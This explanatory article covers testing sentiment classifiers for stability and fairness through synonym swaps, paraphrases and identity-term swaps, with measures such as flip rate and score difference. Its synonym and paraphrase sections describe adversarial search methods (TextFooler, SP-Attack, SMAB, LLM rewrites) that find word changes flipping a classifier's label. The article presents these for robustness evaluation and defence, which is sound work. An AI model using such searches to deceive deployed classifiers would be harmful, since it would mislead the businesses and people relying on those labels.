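# Testing sentiment classifiers for stability and fairness with paraphrases, synonyms and negation

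## Sentiment classifiers and the two comparisons a test can make

A sentiment classifier is a model that gives a text a sentiment label, such as positive or negative, usually with a score. Businesses run these models on product reviews, support messages and social media posts, which are too numerous for staff to read. Two customers with the same complaint will word it differently, and one may mention a Muslim shop assistant where the other mentions a Christian one. Neither difference should affect the label. To check whether it does, a tester can rewrite a sentence and run the classifier on both versions. Changing only the wording tests the classifier's stability, while changing only the social group tests its fairness. Both comparisons are appealing mostly because they need no new human labels, but a failure of stability can look exactly like a failure of fairness.

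### What goes in and what comes out

The input is a text of any length, from a few words to a long review. As Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) points out, "sentiment" means the emotional valence the writer intended, not what the public thinks of the thing the text mentions.

Most classifiers compute a score for each label, typically a probability, and a decision threshold turns the score into a label. With two labels the usual threshold is 0.5, so a positive probability of 0.51 yields "positive" and 0.49 yields "negative". Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead counted any positive probability between one third and two thirds as neutral. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, withheld the label when the classifier's confidence was below 0.6, which set aside 14% of a sample of Yelp reviews. The classifier was right on 41.3% of those reviews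 and on 88.9% of the rest.

The two main kinds of classifier are fine-tuned and prompted. A fine-tuned classifier starts from a pre-trained language model, often a fairly small "encoder" such as BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, put a single linear layer on top of the encoder and trained the whole network on labelled examples, including film reviews. A fine-tuned classifier gives a probability for every label, and its owner can freeze a version and rerun it years later. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that receives the text with an instruction, for instance to reply with only "positive", "neutral" or "negative". It needs no labelled training data, but it generates its label as text, often through a provider's interface that gives no comparable probabilities.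 The provider may also change the model at any time.

A tester can ask an LLM for a numerical score instead, but the score may vary between runs. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, sent GPT-4o the same restaurant review 100 times and asked for a score from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. They also asked another LLM, Mixtral 8x22B, for a label in one prompt and a score in a second, and some reviews with a negative label got fairly high scores. If a prompted model's output changes after a tester rewords a text, it might have changed even without the rewording.

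"Decision models", several of which came out in September and October 2026, fall in between: the user supplies a question and a fixed set of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested them on a task related to sentiment, labelling emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear). The best systems without task-specific training, two decision models and one LLM, scored about one point lower on a 100-point scale than an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset. Other recent comparisons differ on which design is more accurate. Fine-tuned models were more accurate on Turkish sentiment in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), while the best LLMs outperformed every fine-tuned encoder on emotions in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), but took hundreds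 of times as long per sentence. Both designs will probably stay in use, and a rewriting test works with either because it needs only the input text and the output.

### Why accuracy is silent about rewording

The standard measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of texts in a fixed, human-labelled test set that it labels correctly. Each text has only one wording, so accuracy doesn't measure whether a classifier that is right about "The service was slow" would also be right about "We waited ages".

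Measuring accuracy again on a reworded test set can miss many label changes, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose that rewording 1,000 reviews turns 60 correct labels into wrong ones and 60 wrong labels into correct ones. Accuracy stays the same, even though 120 reviews have changed label.

Shroff had two small LLMs paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews, with instructions to keep the sentiment, and ran two sentiment classifiers on the originals and the paraphrases. The classifiers were VADER, which uses a list of scored words, and a version of the encoder RoBERTa fine-tuned on tweets. Accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +5.8 percentage points, mostly upwards, while 11.5% to 17.7% of the paraphrases got a different label from their originals. Shroff reports no check that each paraphrase kept the sentiment, so some labels may have changed because the sentiment did.

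The same pattern appears in a study that did check its paraphrases, though it tested factual questions and mathematics rather than sentiment. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLMs and found that average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5% when questions were paraphrased. But for up to 23% of questions, a model got the original wording right but most of the paraphrases wrong, or the reverse. Similarly, Piccolo and colleagues found that their best systems' overall quality varied by only about one point from prompt to prompt, but individual labels could have varied a good deal more.

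### Testing without a correct label

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why labeling the reworded texts as well rarely works at scale. Failures can be sparse and depend on phrasing, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in the results, and nobody can pay annotators to label them all. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an "oracle" is whatever decides if an output is correct.

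T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way around this problem. The tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs relate as they should, without needing to know the right output for each. Terragni gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 48.37 but can check that the program returns the same result for −48.37.

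A metamorphic relation is the general form of this. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, a study that also catalogues 191 such relations, write it as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Here $f$ is the system under test, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are two or more inputs, $R_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $R_o$ is a relation between the outputs. The system fails the test if the inputs satisfy $R_i$ but the outputs don't satisfy $R_o$. Sentiment tests usually have two inputs, a starting sentence $x$ and a variant $x'$, which is a version of $x$ rewritten for the test. With a prompted LLM, the instruction has to stay fixed while the text changes, or the test would also measure the effect of the prompt.

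Ribeiro and colleagues named the two types of relation that matter most here. In an invariance test, the rewriting should leave the prediction unchanged. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the pair "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should get the same label:

$$\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. The choice of output matters. "Excellent" is stronger than "good", so a higher score for the second sentence would be reasonable, and a test that demanded equal scores would fail a classifier for being right.

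In a directional test, the rewriting should move the prediction in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Ribeiro and colleagues appended "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines. The insult should not make a tweet more positive, and with an allowance of 0.1 for small movements the requirement is

$$s(x') \le s(x) + 0.1$$

where $s$ is the positive score. The tester needs no label for the original tweet.

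These relations check consistency, which is easier to achieve than correctness. A broken classifier that returned "positive" with a score of 0.9 for every input would pass both of the tests above. Catching it would require a directional test in which the label must change, such as one that negates the sentence. Cho and colleagues measured how often a model had one without the other by running about 75,000 tests on sentences with known sentiment labels, using three LLMs that newer models have since overtaken. In 22% of the tests, the model's answer for the original sentence was correct but the relation failed, so a check against the human label would have missed the problem. In another 13%, the relation held although the original answer was wrong.

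Cho and colleagues inspected a sample of the failures by hand, across sentiment and three other tasks, and found that about 62% were genuine faults. They also reran every failed test from the four tasks nine more times. Of these tests, 28% failed on all ten runs and 62% failed on at least six, so chance variation explains some of the failures but probably not most of them.

### A grid of wordings and groups

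Stability and fairness tests both fit this scheme, and a small grid shows how they connect. Take one mildly favourable sentence, word it in two ways, and write each wording once for each of two social groups:

| | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A | The Christian plumber was slow but did a decent job. | The Muslim plumber was slow but did a decent job. |
| Wording B | The Christian plumber took a while but did decent work. | The Muslim plumber took a while but did decent work. |

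Comparing the rows for the same group tests stability, while comparing the columns for the same wording tests fairness. "Christian" and "Muslim" are identity terms, words that indicate a social group. The two sentences in each row form a counterfactual pair, meaning they should differ only in the group they mention. The classifier should give all four sentences the same label.

Many fairness tests look at one row only. Suppose a classifier gives wording A a positive score of 0.56 with "Christian" and 0.47 with "Muslim". With a threshold of 0.5 the label changes from positive to negative, and this looks like bias against Muslims. But here are invented scores for two classifiers that agree completely on wording A:

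| | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1, wording A | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Classifier 1, wording B | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Classifier 2, wording A | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Classifier 2, wording B | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Rewording changes classifier 1's score by only 0.01 or 0.02, while "Muslim" lowers it by about 0.1 in both wordings. We would expect this pattern from a group effect, a change in output that the social group causes beyond what general instability explains. General instability is a tendency to change output under any small rewording, and classifier 2 looks more like a case of it. Harmless rewording moves its score about as much as the group swap does, and in wording B the Muslim plumber gets the higher score. A test that used only wording A could not distinguish the two classifiers.

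Four scores aren't enough to settle the matter either. Classifier 2 could conceivably have a real group effect that reverses with the wording, and finding out would take many sentences. This ambiguity arises whenever a test swaps an identity term, because the swap changes the wording as well as the group.

A well-known real example of a column comparison uses a single wording. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* is the model card, or public description, of a classifier that people downloaded about 3.7 million times in one month of 2023. The card reports 91.3% accuracy and warns that the score for "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" depends heavily on the country. The positive probability is 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan, according to the copy of the card at Microsoft's *distilbert base uncased finetuned sst 2 english*. Neither score is defensible, because the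 sentence expresses no attitude.

A gap of 0.81 is hard to dismiss, but the same classifier also reacts strongly to words that have nothing to do with nationality. A commenter on Language Log found that it scored wanting to buy a given brand of car as negative and having bought one as positive. Testing the film sentence in several other wordings would help show whether the country accounts for the whole gap.

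### Flip rate and score difference

With many pairs, a tester needs a summary number. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the predicted label changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The same formula serves for rows and for columns, which makes the two comparable. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, used it to test LLMs that grade call-centre staff.

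Testing more pairs does not remove the ambiguity of a single pair. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that an LLM's answer flipped in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender unchanged, 14.1% of the answers flipped. The difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the first rate alone could be mistaken for evidence of a serious gender problem. A sentiment classifier may well be steadier than an LLM answering medical questions, but in any task, a flip rate on its own can't separate the effect of the changed attribute from the model's general sensitivity to rewording.

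Flip rate also misses every change that stays on one side of the threshold. Yang and colleagues give the example of a probability that falls from 0.95 to 0.85, which changes the output but not the label and so adds nothing to the flip rate. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would add nothing either, even though a system with Shroff's cut-off of 0.6 would now withhold the label. A move from 0.51 to 0.49, though much smaller, counts as a full flip.

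The score difference picks up what flip rate misses. It is the average size of the change in score:

$$\text{score difference} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| s(x_i') - s(x_i) \right|$$

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report this measure alongside flip rate. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applies it to predicted probabilities for tabular records, where zero means that changing the sensitive attribute never changed the prediction. The measure requires a score, and a prompted LLM may not provide a dependable one.

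The formula uses absolute values, so it discards the direction of each score change, which matters for fairness. In the invented grid, swapping "Christian" for "Muslim" changes classifier 2's score by −0.09 in one wording and +0.09 in the other. The formula gives classifier 2 a score difference of 0.09, close to classifier 1's 0.105. Averaging the signed changes instead gives 0 for classifier 2 and −0.105 for classifier 1.

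## Replacing words with synonyms

Replacing one word with a synonym is the smallest rewording a tester can make. For example, "The waiter was fast" becomes "The waiter was quick", and an invariance test requires the same label for both. Software can produce thousands of these variants, but the results depend on how the replacements are chosen. Two testers with the same classifier and reviews could report flip rates of 1% and 60% because they chose replacements differently.

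### From a word to a variant

Most methods have four steps: choose a word, list candidate replacements, discard the bad ones, and run the classifier on the rest.

A tester can choose the word at random or go through every word that has a known synonym. Other methods look for the words that the prediction depends on most. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced one called TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the original label falls:

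$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_Y(X)$ is the probability of label $Y$ for sentence $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the sentence without the word $w$. If deleting $w$ changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler then starts with the highest-scoring word.

Candidate synonyms can come from four places. One is a thesaurus, which lists real synonyms but mixes those for every sense of a word. In *Precision vs. Perturbation*, Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) tested classifiers on Ukrainian texts, including product reviews, and found that Formula 1 "teams" had been replaced with "commands" because one Ukrainian word has both meanings. The same problem occurs in English. According to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), methods that use the lexical database WordNet do not distinguish between a word's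 senses.

Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", get similar lists. Mudryi and Ignatenko found the words for "not good" and "bad" among the 15 nearest neighbours of the Ukrainian word for "good". Using either as a synonym would invalidate a sentiment test. Jin and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to make the lists for antonyms less similar.

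A masked language model fills a gap in a sentence, so its suggestions usually fit the context but may not mean the same as the original word. In one Ukrainian review, for example, "very nice cookie" became "very nice milk". Mudryi and Ignatenko count this as an error, which is correct if the replacement has to be a synonym, but it seems fine for testing sentiment because the review is still just as positive.

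A replacement word has to preserve the sentiment. It doesn't need to be a synonym to do this, and even a listed synonym can change the sentiment.

The fourth source is a prompted LLM, which processes the whole sentence and can adjust the grammar to fit, but the tester has less control over how much it changes. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having Llama 3.3 70B return a list of every replaced word alongside the rewritten text, so that a person or a program can check each change.

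The usual filters require the replacement word to have the same part of speech as the original, the two sentences to have a minimum similarity as measured by a separate encoder, and sometimes the new sentence to meet a minimum fluency. None of these filters measures sentiment directly. The last step is to run the classifier on the variants that pass and compare the outputs.

### Near-synonyms differ in strength

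Changing "good" to "great" can reasonably raise the sentiment score, and can move a prediction on a five-star scale from four stars to five. An invariance test on such a pair should therefore check only a coarse label, such as positive. A directional test can check that "great" does not score lower than "good".

Synonym tests are harder to judge when a sentence is near the border between two labels. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied a set of metamorphic tests called MMT4NL to two LLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. "This software is very complicated" got a negative label, and replacing "complicated" with "complex" changed the label to neutral. The paper counts this as a failure, but the new label is at least defensible, because "complicated" is usually a complaint, while "complex" can be a plain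 description. GPT-4o also labelled "I'm really hungry" neutral and "I'm really starving" negative, which again matches the difference in strength between the words. Neither model failed when the replacement was about as strong as the original, as with "poor" and "bad" or "stunning" and "gorgeous".

The samples are too small to support conclusions much beyond these examples. Racharak and colleagues took 50 chat messages and wrote most of the variants by hand. With no worked examples in the prompt, each model passed 42 of the 50 synonym tests, or 84% (95% confidence interval about 71% to 92%). Some of the eight failures may also be due to chance, because GPT-4o correctly labelled between 45 and 47 of the original messages across the test types, presumably because repeated runs differed.

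They also give failure rates by type of word. With GPT-4o, for instance, the rate is 71.4% for "action verbs" (where they place "complicated") and 28.6% for feelings. These equal 5/7 and 2/7, which add up to one, so they are probably shares of seven failures and don't show how often replacing a verb causes a failure.

The same experiment included variants that added a gendered subject, and GPT-4o passed 86% of those, about the same as for synonyms. In one failure, it labelled "The traffic is heavy" negative but "She thinks the traffic is heavy" neutral. Racharak and colleagues suggest gender stereotyping as the cause. However, the variant also turns a statement into a report of someone's opinion, and they give no result for "He thinks the traffic is heavy".

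### Random replacement and the search for the worst one

Suppose each sentence $x_i$ has a set $V_i$ of acceptable variants. A random test picks one variant per sentence, and its expected flip rate is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{x' \in V_i}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

A search tries many variants and counts the sentence as a failure if any of them changes the label:

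$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{x' \in V_i}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

Suppose a test uses 100 sentences with 50 variants each. If exactly one variant flips the label in 60 of the sentences, and none does in the other 40, then $R$ is 60 out of 5,000, or 1.2%, while $W$ is 60%. $R$ estimates how stable the classifier is when customers happen to word things differently. $W$ matters more if someone is trying to fool the classifier or a developer wants to find its weakest point.

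TextFooler searches for word replacements that change a classifier's prediction. For each important word, it tries up to 50 words with nearby embeddings. If any of them changes the predicted label, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. On film reviews, this cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about 17% of the words.

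Jin and colleagues then repeated the attack on the same share of words, but chose the words at random. Accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Even this drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary synonym replacement, because TextFooler still searched for the most damaging replacement for each randomly chosen word.

The reported failure rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows, and more attempts will usually raise it even though the classifier is unchanged. On Ukrainian reviews, Mudryi and Ignatenko found that the worst single synonym replacement lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the classifier. An adapted TextFooler, which could change several words and ran the classifier more than 110 times per review, lowered it by 28 to 40 points.

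Two further differences make the rates hard to compare. Attack studies usually report a success rate among sentences the classifier first labelled correctly, which requires human labels, whereas a flip rate covers all sentences. A search also tends to select bad variants. If one candidate in 50 reverses the sentiment, a random test will use it 2% of the time, but a search for label changes will probably find it and count it as a failure. The effect can be large. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tightened the filters for meaning and grammar in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, attack success fell by over 70 percentage points.

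For fairness testing, $R$ is normally the better comparison, because the flip rate for group swaps is an average over pairs that nobody selected for their effect. Almost any classifier would look fair if that rate were compared with the flip rate from a worst-case synonym search.

### Words that flip many sentences

Many successful attacks change only one word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, a study led from MIT, measured how much damage each word in a classifier's vocabulary can do. Their measure $\kappa(w)$ is the share of correctly classified sentences whose label flips when $w$ replaces some word in the sentence, at whichever position works. The classifier's robustness $\rho$ follows from the average over the vocabulary $V$:

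$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

For a BERT classifier of film reviews, $\rho$ was 83.8%, so an average word could flip the classification of about 16% of the sentences. About 95% of words could flip at least 12.4% of the classifications, and the most powerful 0.1% could flip up to 49.4%. Computing the exact values took 115 hours on a graphics processor, so Xu and colleagues also developed a faster estimate that tests the most promising replacements first.

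An MIT News article by Chandler (2025), *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, reports that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all label reversals in some applications. The paper's figure is instead the share of sentences that a single powerful word can flip. Weaker words produce nearly all the flips because there are so many of them. Even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every sentence, they would account for only about 0.6% of the sentence-and-word combinations that flip.

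Not every flip is a mistake, because $\kappa$ does not account for changes in meaning. According to an appendix in the first version of *Single Word Change is All You Need*, the ten most powerful words for film reviews are mostly negative words such as "never". Adding "never" to a favourable review may well make it unfavourable, so a low $\rho$ can reflect a classifier that responds correctly to negation.

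SP-Attack, the method that Xu and colleagues built on this measure, adds the missing checks. It tries 50 powerful words at every position in a sentence, collects the variants that change the label, and picks the best by similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 93.5% of the film reviews, and human raters mostly agreed that the sentiment was unchanged. Retraining the classifier on single-word variants reduced the success rate to 61.8% and barely affected ordinary accuracy. The variants used for retraining were not checked for meaning, though, so the classifier may also have learned to ignore some words that do reverse a review's sentiment.

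*SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) measures a word's "sensitivity", the effect of taking it out of a sentence, whereas $\kappa$ measures the effect of putting it in. A masked language model replaces the word in sentences that contain it, and the method records whether the label changes. A multi-armed bandit algorithm concentrates the trials on words that look influential instead of testing every word equally often. The method needs neither human labels nor access to the classifier's internals.

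They measured sensitivity on the airline tweets that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, "Newark" scored 0.04 and the name "Jeremy" 0.09, while "creepy", in an added "You are creepy", scored 0.76. A good classifier should produce roughly these scores, because the replacements need not be synonyms and "creepy" carries the sentiment. The score of 0.93 for a random user handle is more worrying, because the handle carries no sentiment. Sensitivity is most useful for finding words like this, which affect the classifier's prediction but should not.

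Sensitive words can also help find rewrites that change a classifier's label. Pandey and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite film-review sentences so that its own label for them would change. It succeeded 22.2% of the time when told to replace at most two words with synonyms, and up to 52.1% of the time when the prompt named the two most sensitive words. Qwen 2.5 7B improved only slightly, from 36.7% with the plain synonym instruction to at most 37.2% when the prompt named the sensitive words.

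### Synonyms compared with changed syntax

Testers would benefit from knowing whether new words affect a classifier more than a new sentence structure does. Kostić and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on 23 LLMs, but none of their tasks was sentiment analysis. They used multiple-choice exam questions, questions about Wikipedia passages, and clinical cases. They made two versions of each item, one with synonyms throughout and one with the same words but rearranged main clauses, for example from active to passive.

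On the exam questions, synonyms lowered average accuracy by 7.72 percentage points and syntactic changes lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that LLMs rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar. However, the synonym edits were larger. They also reworded the answer options, changing Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the theory's name. The syntactic edit in their example left the options unchanged.

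The Wikipedia task gives some idea of how much this matters, because its synonym version had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, scores dropped by 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for syntax. The tasks differ in other ways, but altered answers and technical terms seem to explain a good part of the larger gap.

Larger models also lost more accuracy on the exam questions, though this is partly because some of the smallest models started near or below chance and had little accuracy to lose. On the other two tasks, larger models tended to lose less.

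Synonyms could easily matter more than syntax in sentiment analysis, where one or two words often determine the sentiment of a whole text. Testing this would require synonym and syntax edits of similar size, a check that each edit preserved the sentiment, and a count of label changes as well as a measure of accuracy.

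## Paraphrasing and restructuring sentences

Reviews by two customers with the same opinion usually differ by more than one synonym. One may start with the food and the other with the wait, or the reviews may share hardly any words. Testers imitate this variation with paraphrases, but "paraphrasing" can mean reordering the same words, choosing new ones or adding information, and each of these can alter the sentiment in a different way.

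### Reordering, free paraphrase and added context

Consider the review "The waiter ignored us for an hour, but the food was excellent." Here are some possible variants:

| Operation | Variant | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering (passive) | We were ignored by the waiter for an hour, but the food was excellent. | Very little |
| Reordering (fronted phrase) | For an hour the waiter ignored us, but the food was excellent. | Slightly more emphasis on the wait |
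| Reordering (swapped clauses) | The food was excellent, but the waiter ignored us for an hour. | The overall verdict |
| Free paraphrase | Service was painfully slow, though we loved what we ate. | The strength of both opinions |
| Added context | The waiter ignored us for an hour on New Year's Eve, but the food was excellent. | The blame for the wait |
| Added context | The waiter ignored us for an hour, but the food was excellent and we have booked again. | The overall verdict |

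The passive and the fronted phrase should not change the label, so an invariance test suits both. Swapping the clauses is riskier, even though the words stay the same. Many readers would call the result a negative review, because the clause after "but" usually gives the writer's conclusion. In *FLUKE*, a study of how models react to small changes in a text, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) told their human annotators to use words like "but" to find the main sentiment. An invariance test on the swapped clauses could fail a classifier for using "but" in the same way.

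Even changing a sentence to the passive can shift its emphasis if the new version leaves out who acted. "The waiter ignored us for an hour" might become "We were ignored for an hour", which no longer mentions the waiter. This matters if a restaurant uses the classifier to rate its staff.

Free paraphrases, like near-synonyms, can change the strength of the sentiment. "Painfully slow" may be harsher than the original, so the test should compare only coarse labels. When a paraphrase adds context, the right test depends on what was added. If the customer says they will book again, that favors the restaurant, so a directional test can require that the positive score doesn't fall. If the customer mentions that it was New Year's Eve, that partly excuses the waiter, and it isn't obvious how the score should change.

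### Four ways to generate them

The oldest method applies rules to a parse, a breakdown of a sentence into nested phrases. "He eats apples" consists of a noun phrase ("He") and a verb phrase ("eats apples"), which contains another noun phrase ("apples"). A rule for the passive moves the last noun phrase to the front, changes the verb form and puts the old subject after "by". The tester knows exactly what changed, but the rule works only on some sentences ("The food was excellent" has no passive), and an error in the parse can produce nonsense.

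A second method gives a neural network the sentence together with the parse that the paraphrase should have. Iyyer and colleagues introduced one such network, SCPN, in 2018 and trained it on millions of paraphrase pairs. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, built a network called SynPG that needs only ordinary sentences. In training, it receives the words of a sentence without their order, plus the parse, and learns to rebuild the sentence by minimising

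$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i = x_i \mid \bar{x}, p_x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the unordered list of words, $p_x$ is the parse and $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$ are the words produced so far. The word list contains no order, so the network has to get the order from the parse. A tester can then supply a different parse and get the sentence back in a new structure. The training procedure also hides each word with a probability of 40%, which forces the network to guess words and makes it more likely to use new ones in its paraphrases.

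Writing out a full parse is laborious, so users can supply just the top two levels and let a second network fill in the rest. The paraphrase can go wrong when the requested structure has a slot that the original sentence can't fill. For example, when SynPG was given a structure with an opening adverb, it turned "she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" into "perhaps she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood", which adds content instead of only reordering the sentence.

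Back-translation, the third method, translates the sentence into another language and back. When Huang and Chang did this through German, "these children are gonna die if we don't act now" came back as "these children will die if we do not act now", with the clauses in the same order. SynPG, given a parse with the condition first, produced "if we don't act now, these children will die".

The extra control lowered quality somewhat. Human raters judged 86% of the back-translations to be paraphrases, ignoring grammatical errors, against 76% of SynPG's outputs. Only 44% of SynPG's outputs were both paraphrases and grammatical, and only 29% also had the requested structure. Back-translation, which was not given the requested structure, met all three criteria 11% of the time.

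More recent studies mostly prompt an LLM, which writes fluently and accepts a plain instruction such as "change this sentence to the passive". But it may change more than the tester asked for. Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o, discarded variants with more edits than expected, and had people check the rest. The checkers accepted about 93% of the rewrites into casual English but only 76% of the passives, so the output needs checking even when the instruction is a simple grammatical one.

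### Restructured film reviews, with five tries each

Huang and Chang also measured how restructuring sentences affects a sentiment classifier, using SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their classifier was right on 91.9% of the original test sentences but failed on restructured versions of 46.7% of the examples.

That figure depends heavily on how broken sentences were counted. SCPN generated five candidates for each sentence, and the sentence counted as broken if the classifier got any of them wrong. This is the search rate $W$ from the discussion of synonyms, not the random rate $R$. If the classifier got a share $r$ of all candidates wrong, the broken rate could be between $r$ and $5r$, so 46.7% is compatible with $r$ as low as 9.3%.

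A simple model shows how the number of candidates matters. If each of $k$ candidates independently had the same chance $p$ of fooling the classifier, the broken rate would be

$$B = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $k = 5$ and $B = 46.7\%$, $p$ is about 12%. With 20 candidates, the same classifier would have a broken rate of about 92%. Real broken rates rise more slowly because some sentences are much more fragile than others and account for many of the failures. Still, a broken rate means little unless the study also gives the number of candidates.

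Huang and Chang do not report having people check SCPN's candidates in this experiment, so the sentiment of some of the 46.7% may really have changed.

They then tried to fix the problem by training on restructured sentences. SynPG generated four versions of every training sentence, each of which kept the original label. The broken rate fell from 46.7% to 39.6%, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 91.9% to 88.9%. That is a poor trade for most users, who would get three more errors in every hundred ordinary reviews and a classifier that is still easy to break. The same training helped more on two tasks that compare pairs of sentences. In one of them, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the broken rate fell from 58.3% to 33.9%.

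Poor paraphrases in the extra training data may explain part of the lost accuracy. Raters had judged 24% of SynPG's outputs not to be paraphrases. If a similar share of the film reviews had changed meaning, some would have carried the wrong label.

Existing sentiment tools had similar trouble with paraphrases. In *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools* (VLDB 2021), Mammar Kouadri and colleagues compared six tools on paraphrased documents from five public datasets. They found that a single tool often gave different labels to documents with the same meaning, and that the tools also disagreed with one another. Only the first kind of inconsistency fails an invariance test, because two tools can disagree on every document even if each labels paraphrases consistently.

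### Fluent changes and spelling mistakes

*FLUKE* is a better guide to ordinary rewording because it compares each original with one variant that people have checked. Otmakhova and colleagues made 17 types of change to texts from four classification tasks, including sentiment analysis on SST-2, and applied 13 of those types to mathematics problems and written instructions. The changes range from a misspelt word to a full rewrite in Singlish, the creole English of Singapore. The revised version covers three fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1), all of which newer models have since overtaken.

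Their measure, "unrobustness", is the percentage of pairs in which the model is right on one version and wrong on the other:

$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 if not, and $m_i$ is defined the same way for the variant. When there are only two labels and the variant has the same correct label as the original, $U$ is the flip rate.

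These are the average values of $U$ on sentiment, with about 100 sentences for each type of change:

| Change | Fine-tuned models | LLMs | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluative word or phrase | 15.7 | 13.2 | 14.1 |
| Active to passive | 9.3 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Singlish | 9.1 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Casual style | 7.7 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Replaced word | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Capitalisation | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
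| Spelling | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Punctuation | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Fluent rewrites caused more failures than spelling or punctuation mistakes, and Otmakhova and colleagues report the same pattern for most of their other tasks. Changing sentences to the passive caused more failures than misspelling in seven of the eight models and the same number in Llama 3.1. But all eight models were tested on the same sentences, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The failure rates for individual models are also imprecise. For example, GPT-4o's 4% rate for the passive has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

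It isn't clear that fluency explains the gap. A misspelling changes a letter or two, while a passive rearranges a whole clause, so the size of the edit may explain much of the gap. Edit size may also affect the comparison between words and syntax. In *FLUKE*, the passive did more damage than replacing a word, whereas Kostić and colleagues found on other tasks that synonyms did more damage than rearranged clauses. But neither study matched the size of its edits, and the word replacements in *FLUKE* include idioms and made-up words as well as synonyms.

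The largest figure in the table, for added context, is the hardest to interpret because an extra evaluative word, as in "She coldly turns her down", can legitimately change the sentiment. Otmakhova and colleagues describe a procedure in which people relabel the variants, but for sentiment they report its results only for negation. If an added word changed the sentiment of a review and the reference label stayed the same, a correct prediction would count as a failure.

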